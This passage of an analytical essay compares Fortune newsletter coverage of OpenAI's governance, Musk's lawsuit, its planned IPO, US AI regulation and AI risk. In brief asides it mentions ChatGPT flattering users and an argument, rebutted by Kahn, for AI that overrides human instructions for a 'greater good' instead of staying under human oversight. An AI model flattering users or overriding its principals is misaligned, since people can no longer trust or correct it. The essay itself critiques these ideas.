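The concession on AGI also weakened the nonprofit. Microsoft's earlier rights had excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have declined to sell it if that served humanity best. Not For Private Gain called the end of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI "a poignant loss", but accepted that this right would have been hard to combine with selling shares to the public. Oreskovic had worried that investors would dilute the nonprofit's votes, but Microsoft instead obtained a contract covering the technology that the nonprofit existed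 to govern.

### Musk's lawsuit and bid

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He lost in May solely on timing grounds, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders misused a charity's assets.

Kahn headlined his Eye on AI issue of 5 May 2026 "Musk's court fight against OpenAI produces more heat than light". The case did produce some evidence relevant to the nonprofit's independence. *OpenAI Report Card* says documents from the case showed that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the deal with California. Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. The review calls this self-dealing. Owning shares in a supplier doesn't prove that the contract was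 bad, but it does give the people who run both boards another personal interest to set aside when they make decisions.

A second bid by Musk would now be difficult because any sale of the company needs the nonprofit's approval, and he would have to persuade the same board that rejected him in 2025. This barrier may be partly deliberate. Not For Private Gain noted a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk. The protection against dilution that Oreskovic hoped for therefore also protects OpenAI's existing leaders.

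### The planned share offering

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced a confidential filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, its first formal step toward selling shares to the public. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported that the company said an offering might "be a while" because some plans were easier to carry out as a private company. Later that month, there were reports that Altman might wait until 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*.

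In September, Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026 for safety reasons, telling Fortune's editor-in-chief that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He may have been sincere, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Its losses were widening and Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November, Brockman said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

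An offering would bring in many more shareholders who care about the share price, though it would not by itself change who appoints the directors. Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI explains the risks of its structure. They warn investors that the nonprofit has a legal duty to put its mission ahead of the share price. This warning is hard to reconcile with Weissman's view that the nonprofit's control is illusory, because if he is right, shareholders have little to fear from the nonprofit.

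## Risk and regulation in the hands of Oreskovic, Kahn and Goldman

When Oreskovic wrote about risk in Eye on AI, he usually focused on who gets to decide, such as who controls OpenAI or whether a machine should judge a court case. Kahn and Goldman covered that too, but they also wrote about models that misbehave and people who misuse them. They had far more chances, since Goldman wrote 36 and Kahn 33 of the 82 issues from 4 March to 16 December 2025.

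### The dangers Kahn and Goldman put in their headlines

On 15 April 2025, three weeks before the OpenAI issue, Kahn wrote about the race to AGI. His headline, as Fortune lists it, was that the industry's forecasts for human-like AGI were getting shorter while safety was getting "increasingly short shrift". The danger is that companies will have less time to make powerful systems safe and will put less effort into it. If they fail, they could harm people who never bought anything from them. Kahn had been more skeptical in November 2022, when his headline, also from Fortune's list, was that readers should not assume generative AI would lead to AGI.

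Goldman argued in her headline of 27 May 2025 that when a model misbehaves, "the public deserves to know" and to understand what the behavior means. The headline ran with a photograph of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so the model was probably one of Anthropic's. Helping the public understand the behavior is harder than disclosing it, because when a developer publishes a strange result from an artificial test, readers may think the same thing is happening to customers. A company buying AI therefore needs to know the conditions under which the model misbehaved and whether its own staff might create similar ones.

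Goldman wrote about such dangers more often than Kahn did. Judging by headlines, nine of her 36 issues in that period were about safety, security or misuse, compared with five of Kahn's 33 on a generous count. Her subjects in Fortune's list for that summer include a fake voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and researchers' attempts to keep AI from teaching people to build biological weapons. Kahn wrote more about whether AI was paying off for companies and changing their work.

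On 2 December 2025 Kahn combined the two subjects. His headline, according to Fortune, was about how Anthropic's "safety first approach won over big business", and how its engineers used its AI, Claude. In this account safety is a selling point, and customers who choose a less careful supplier bear the risk. The claim is plausible but hard to prove, because businesses may have bought Claude mainly for being good at their work. It is also a little hard to reconcile with Kahn's April headline, because competition should not squeeze safety so badly if customers reward it. Both could still be true if buyers care about reliability at work and much less about dangers to everyone else.

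Headlines are better evidence of which danger the newsletter put first than of how well the writer argued. Kahn's issue on Washington shows more of his method.

### Kahn on Washington's turn toward regulation

Kahn spent much of a week in Washington before writing the issue of 19 May 2026. Kahn (2026), in *The times they are a-changin’*, reported that the Trump administration was moving from dismantling AI rules toward a possible federal license for AI models. He had already written about enforcing AI rules and about the European Union's plans for liability in the summer and autumn of 2022, as Fortune's list from that period shows.

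He attributed the change partly to public anger. He cited polls in which most Americans were more fearful than hopeful about AI, by a margin of up to 40 percentage points. Seven in ten opposed data centers in their own communities. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Republicans, independents and Democrats.

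Kahn thought OpenAI was responding to the same pressure. The company had just endorsed a federal bill on children's online safety and an Illinois bill, SB 315, which would require frontier labs to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits and report serious incidents. OpenAI had earlier opposed a very similar bill in California.

The other cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model with what Kahn called "superhuman hacking skills". Anthropic had shared a version with selected companies so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The administration had reportedly vetoed a plan to include more companies, possibly because it feared the model would fall into the wrong hands. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also helping to decide which foreign banks and financial authorities could use it. Kahn concluded that Mythos was already under "an ad hoc licensing regime".

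Such a model puts at risk anyone who relies on software that hackers could breach. But Kahn spent more of the essay on the political danger to Republicans, who could lose votes in November if the White House misjudged the public mood. He had good evidence for that danger, but his evidence for the danger from Mythos itself was mostly that officials had reacted to it, which shows they were worried but not how likely an attack was.

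His most confident source was Brad Carson, a former congressman who has a stake in the issue because he runs a group that campaigns for tech regulation. Carson compared Mythos to El Alamein, the 1942 battle after which Britain began winning the Second World War. In making that comparison, he assumed that his side would win.

Kahn was more careful about China. The United States had restricted exports of AI chips to China, ostensibly to deny it a military advantage. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Kahn there was little evidence that this had worked. Many military uses, such as steering drones, don't need the large language models that require huge numbers of advanced chips. Feldgoise thought the controls had probably slowed the spread of AI through China's economy. Kahn therefore suggested that the United States might be able to relax them in return for China's cooperation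 on governing AI.

Kahn expected readers to conclude that regulation was coming. He thought some kind of AI law was "almost guaranteed" if Democrats won either house of Congress, though he gave companies no advice on preparing for one. Later events partly support his prediction. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI. Kahn also kept covering licensing. His 16 June headline, as listed by Fortune, said the country now had a licensing regime it "just doesn't want to admit".

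At the bottom of the issue, Kahn discussed an argument by an OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon." Roon had said that organizations handing more of their operations to AI will outcompete those that insist on human oversight and on systems people can understand. Kahn compared this to move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in a famous Go match. Human experts thought the move was a mistake, but it proved brilliant. A rule that people must understand every decision could therefore block some of the best ones.

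Kahn answered that an AI should at least be able to tell people how confident it is. DeepMind had done this with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so that biologists would know when to be skeptical of its predictions. He accepted that an AI that never overrides instructions will sometimes get worse results, but he was still wary of one that ignores people for some "greater good", and asked whether humanity was willing to be "infantilized" for the sake of better answers. A measure of confidence would help with ordinary mistakes, but much less with a model that was confidently pursuing the wrong goal.

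### The same questions put to Oreskovic's essay

| | Oreskovic, 6 May 2025 | Kahn, 19 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | OpenAI's need for profit overrides its mission | Hackers get hold of powerful AI, and voters turn against the technology |
| Who bears it? | The nonprofit and the public it is meant to serve | People and companies with vulnerable software, and politicians |
| What is the evidence? | Statements by the companies and Musk's lawyer, and press reports | Polls, government decisions, press reports and interviews |
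| What should a business reader conclude? | OpenAI's reversal did not settle who controls it | Regulation is coming |

Though their subjects differ, the two lead essays are both about who can stop a company from doing what it wants with AI, and neither gives executives advice they can act on immediately. Kahn started from something a model could do, but Oreskovic didn't discuss what OpenAI's models could do, and much of his argument would apply equally well to a charitable hospital that needed investors.

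Kahn's reporting was also stronger, partly because he had spent days talking to people in Washington, while Oreskovic was reacting overnight to an announcement. That doesn't explain the choice of subject, though. Oreskovic's issue did cover risks to users in the items and links below the lead essay.

### Machines as judges, and what the insiders feared

In his issue of 10 January 2023, Oreskovic wrote about DoNotPay, a company that sells automated legal help. It had announced that its AI would argue a case in traffic court, with the defendant secretly wearing an earpiece and repeating whatever the AI told him. Oreskovic dismissed the plan as mostly a stunt and argued that AI would matter more as a judge or juror than as a lawyer.

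He pointed out that algorithms already make many judgments about people. They choose what appears in a social media feed, and at some insurers they make the first decision on whether a claim is fraudulent. He then imagined a jury of 12 bots, each trained to hold different values. One might favor gun rights, and another might favor rehabilitation over punishment. To stop lawyers from gaming the system, the court would shuffle the bots' values before every trial, drawing on thousands or millions of possible combinations.

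Oreskovic called all this "super fanciful" and said AI was more likely to take over decisions in lending and medical treatment. The danger was that bias and error would harm the people being judged. He offered no study of how often such systems go wrong, and asked readers only for "awareness and discussion".

He did have a good example in the same issue. Meta was settling US Department of Justice charges that it had aimed housing ads at users according to race, religion and other characteristics. It had built a new AI system to prevent such discrimination. Oreskovic reported this as a separate news item and did not connect it to his essay, although it showed both the problem and one attempt to fix it.

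He didn't ask who would choose which values the bots on his imaginary jury could hold, and in what proportions. Whoever chose would have a lot of influence over verdicts. He did ask that kind of question about OpenAI in 2025.

Hearing (2023), in *A.I. chatbot lawyer backs away from first court case defense after threats*, reported 16 days later that DoNotPay had dropped the courtroom plan. The company's chief executive said he would have faced jail. Oreskovic was right to expect little from the plan, but the threat of prosecution stopped it, and he had not discussed whether it was legal.

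The research item in that issue was about a Microsoft system that could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. Oreskovic was impressed, and reported that Microsoft was keeping it from the public because of the risk of impersonation. He had picked out an important risk two and a half years before Goldman's issue on the fake Rubio.

In his December 2022 report on Fortune's conference, Oreskovic let other people describe the dangers. He promised notes of caution from people who understood the technology "better than anyone". Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University spoke of excitement mixed with responsibility. The investor Reid Hoffman warned that people could use freely available models to make spam bots. James Manyika of Google told the audience that many in the industry "embrace regulation". Hoffman argued that companies should not wait for a regulator who might not understand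 the technology.

These people were worth quoting for their expertise, but Manyika worked for a company selling AI and Hoffman had just cofounded one. The issue included nobody from outside the field who had been harmed by AI or wanted to restrict it. A reader could easily conclude that the industry had noticed the risks and would handle them. His October 2022 issue on robot makers was also about companies promising to restrain themselves.

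### His columns in other newsletters

Oreskovic has written about AI much more often for Fortune's other newsletters. Three of those columns cover subjects similar to those in his Eye on AI issues, though only one has much to do with control.

Oreskovic (2023) published "AI moves fast. Let's hope it doesn't break things" on 23 October 2023 in Data Sheet, then Fortune's daily newsletter on the business of tech. The headline plays on Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", and has the most openly worried tone of the three. An item in the same edition, based on a MarketWatch report, described doubts about whether AI products worked, made money or gave companies a lasting advantage, which is a risk to investors. The column is now mainly of historical interest because the technology and the money have changed so much since.

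"China's response to Trump's AI Action Plan? Ship powerful new AI products" appeared on 28 July 2025, according to Fortune's *Newsletters* page. It almost certainly belonged to Fortune Tech, because Oreskovic wrote a column on each of the five weekdays up to that date and Andrew Nusca, who usually writes Fortune Tech, returned the next day. Oreskovic emphasized competition between countries, whereas Goldman, covering Trump's AI agenda in Eye on AI on 24 July, had emphasized what the government was neglecting. Her headline was that Silicon Valley had won while ethics and safety got "left behind".

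On 3 April 2026, probably also in Fortune Tech, Oreskovic wrote about OpenAI's purchase of a tech talk show, under a headline that began "With an IPO on the horizon, OpenAI needs to own the narrative". Of the three pieces, this is the closest to the May 2025 essay, because both connect OpenAI's need for investors with its wish for control, though in 2026 OpenAI wanted to control its public image.

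Money and competition therefore recur in his work, as one would expect from a tech editor at a business magazine. Control of a frontier lab recurs less clearly. He has also covered the technical side. In July 2023 he reported a former OpenAI executive's warning that AI could become too independent to control, according to Fortune's list of his work. In June 2026 he wrote about how people could check the growing amount of work AI agents do, according to Fortune. Neither article appeared as a newsletter column.

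### Is money and control a good way to cover risk?

Who controls an AI lab and its models often matters to executives who choose budgets and suppliers. A company that builds its products on one lab's models needs to know who could change the lab's prices, sell it or halt a release. Outsiders can check much of this in contracts and corporate filings, which is rarely possible with claims about how a model will behave. With Mythos, for example, a government official could refuse access to a bank that wanted to use the model to find weaknesses in its systems, however well the model worked.

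Financial pressure also explains some safety decisions that might otherwise seem purely technical. A lab that has to grow quickly to repay its investors has a reason to shorten testing, which helps explain Kahn's concern in April 2025 about neglected safety. Oreskovic's questions about who could overrule OpenAI's business were therefore relevant to safety, even though he did not discuss testing.

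But a buyer can learn from ownership only who has the power to act. A board with full veto power still has to find out that a model is dangerous, and a well-governed lab can release one that leaks data or deceives its users. An executive about to let an AI agent into the company's accounts needs to know how often it makes mistakes, whether it stays within its permissions, and whether anyone can stop it. Oreskovic's essay doesn't help with that. Goldman's writing on what developers should disclose when models misbehave is much more useful here, and so is Kahn's point about confidence.

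This objection is serious, but it applies more to relying on Oreskovic alone than to his decision to write about control that day. Goldman's issue on why ChatGPT had started flattering people came out five days earlier, so regular readers got both subjects within a week. It is not known whether any of them changed a budget or a supplier as a result. Oreskovic could still have connected the two subjects himself by also asking what the nonprofit would need to know about a model before it could decide to stop the model.
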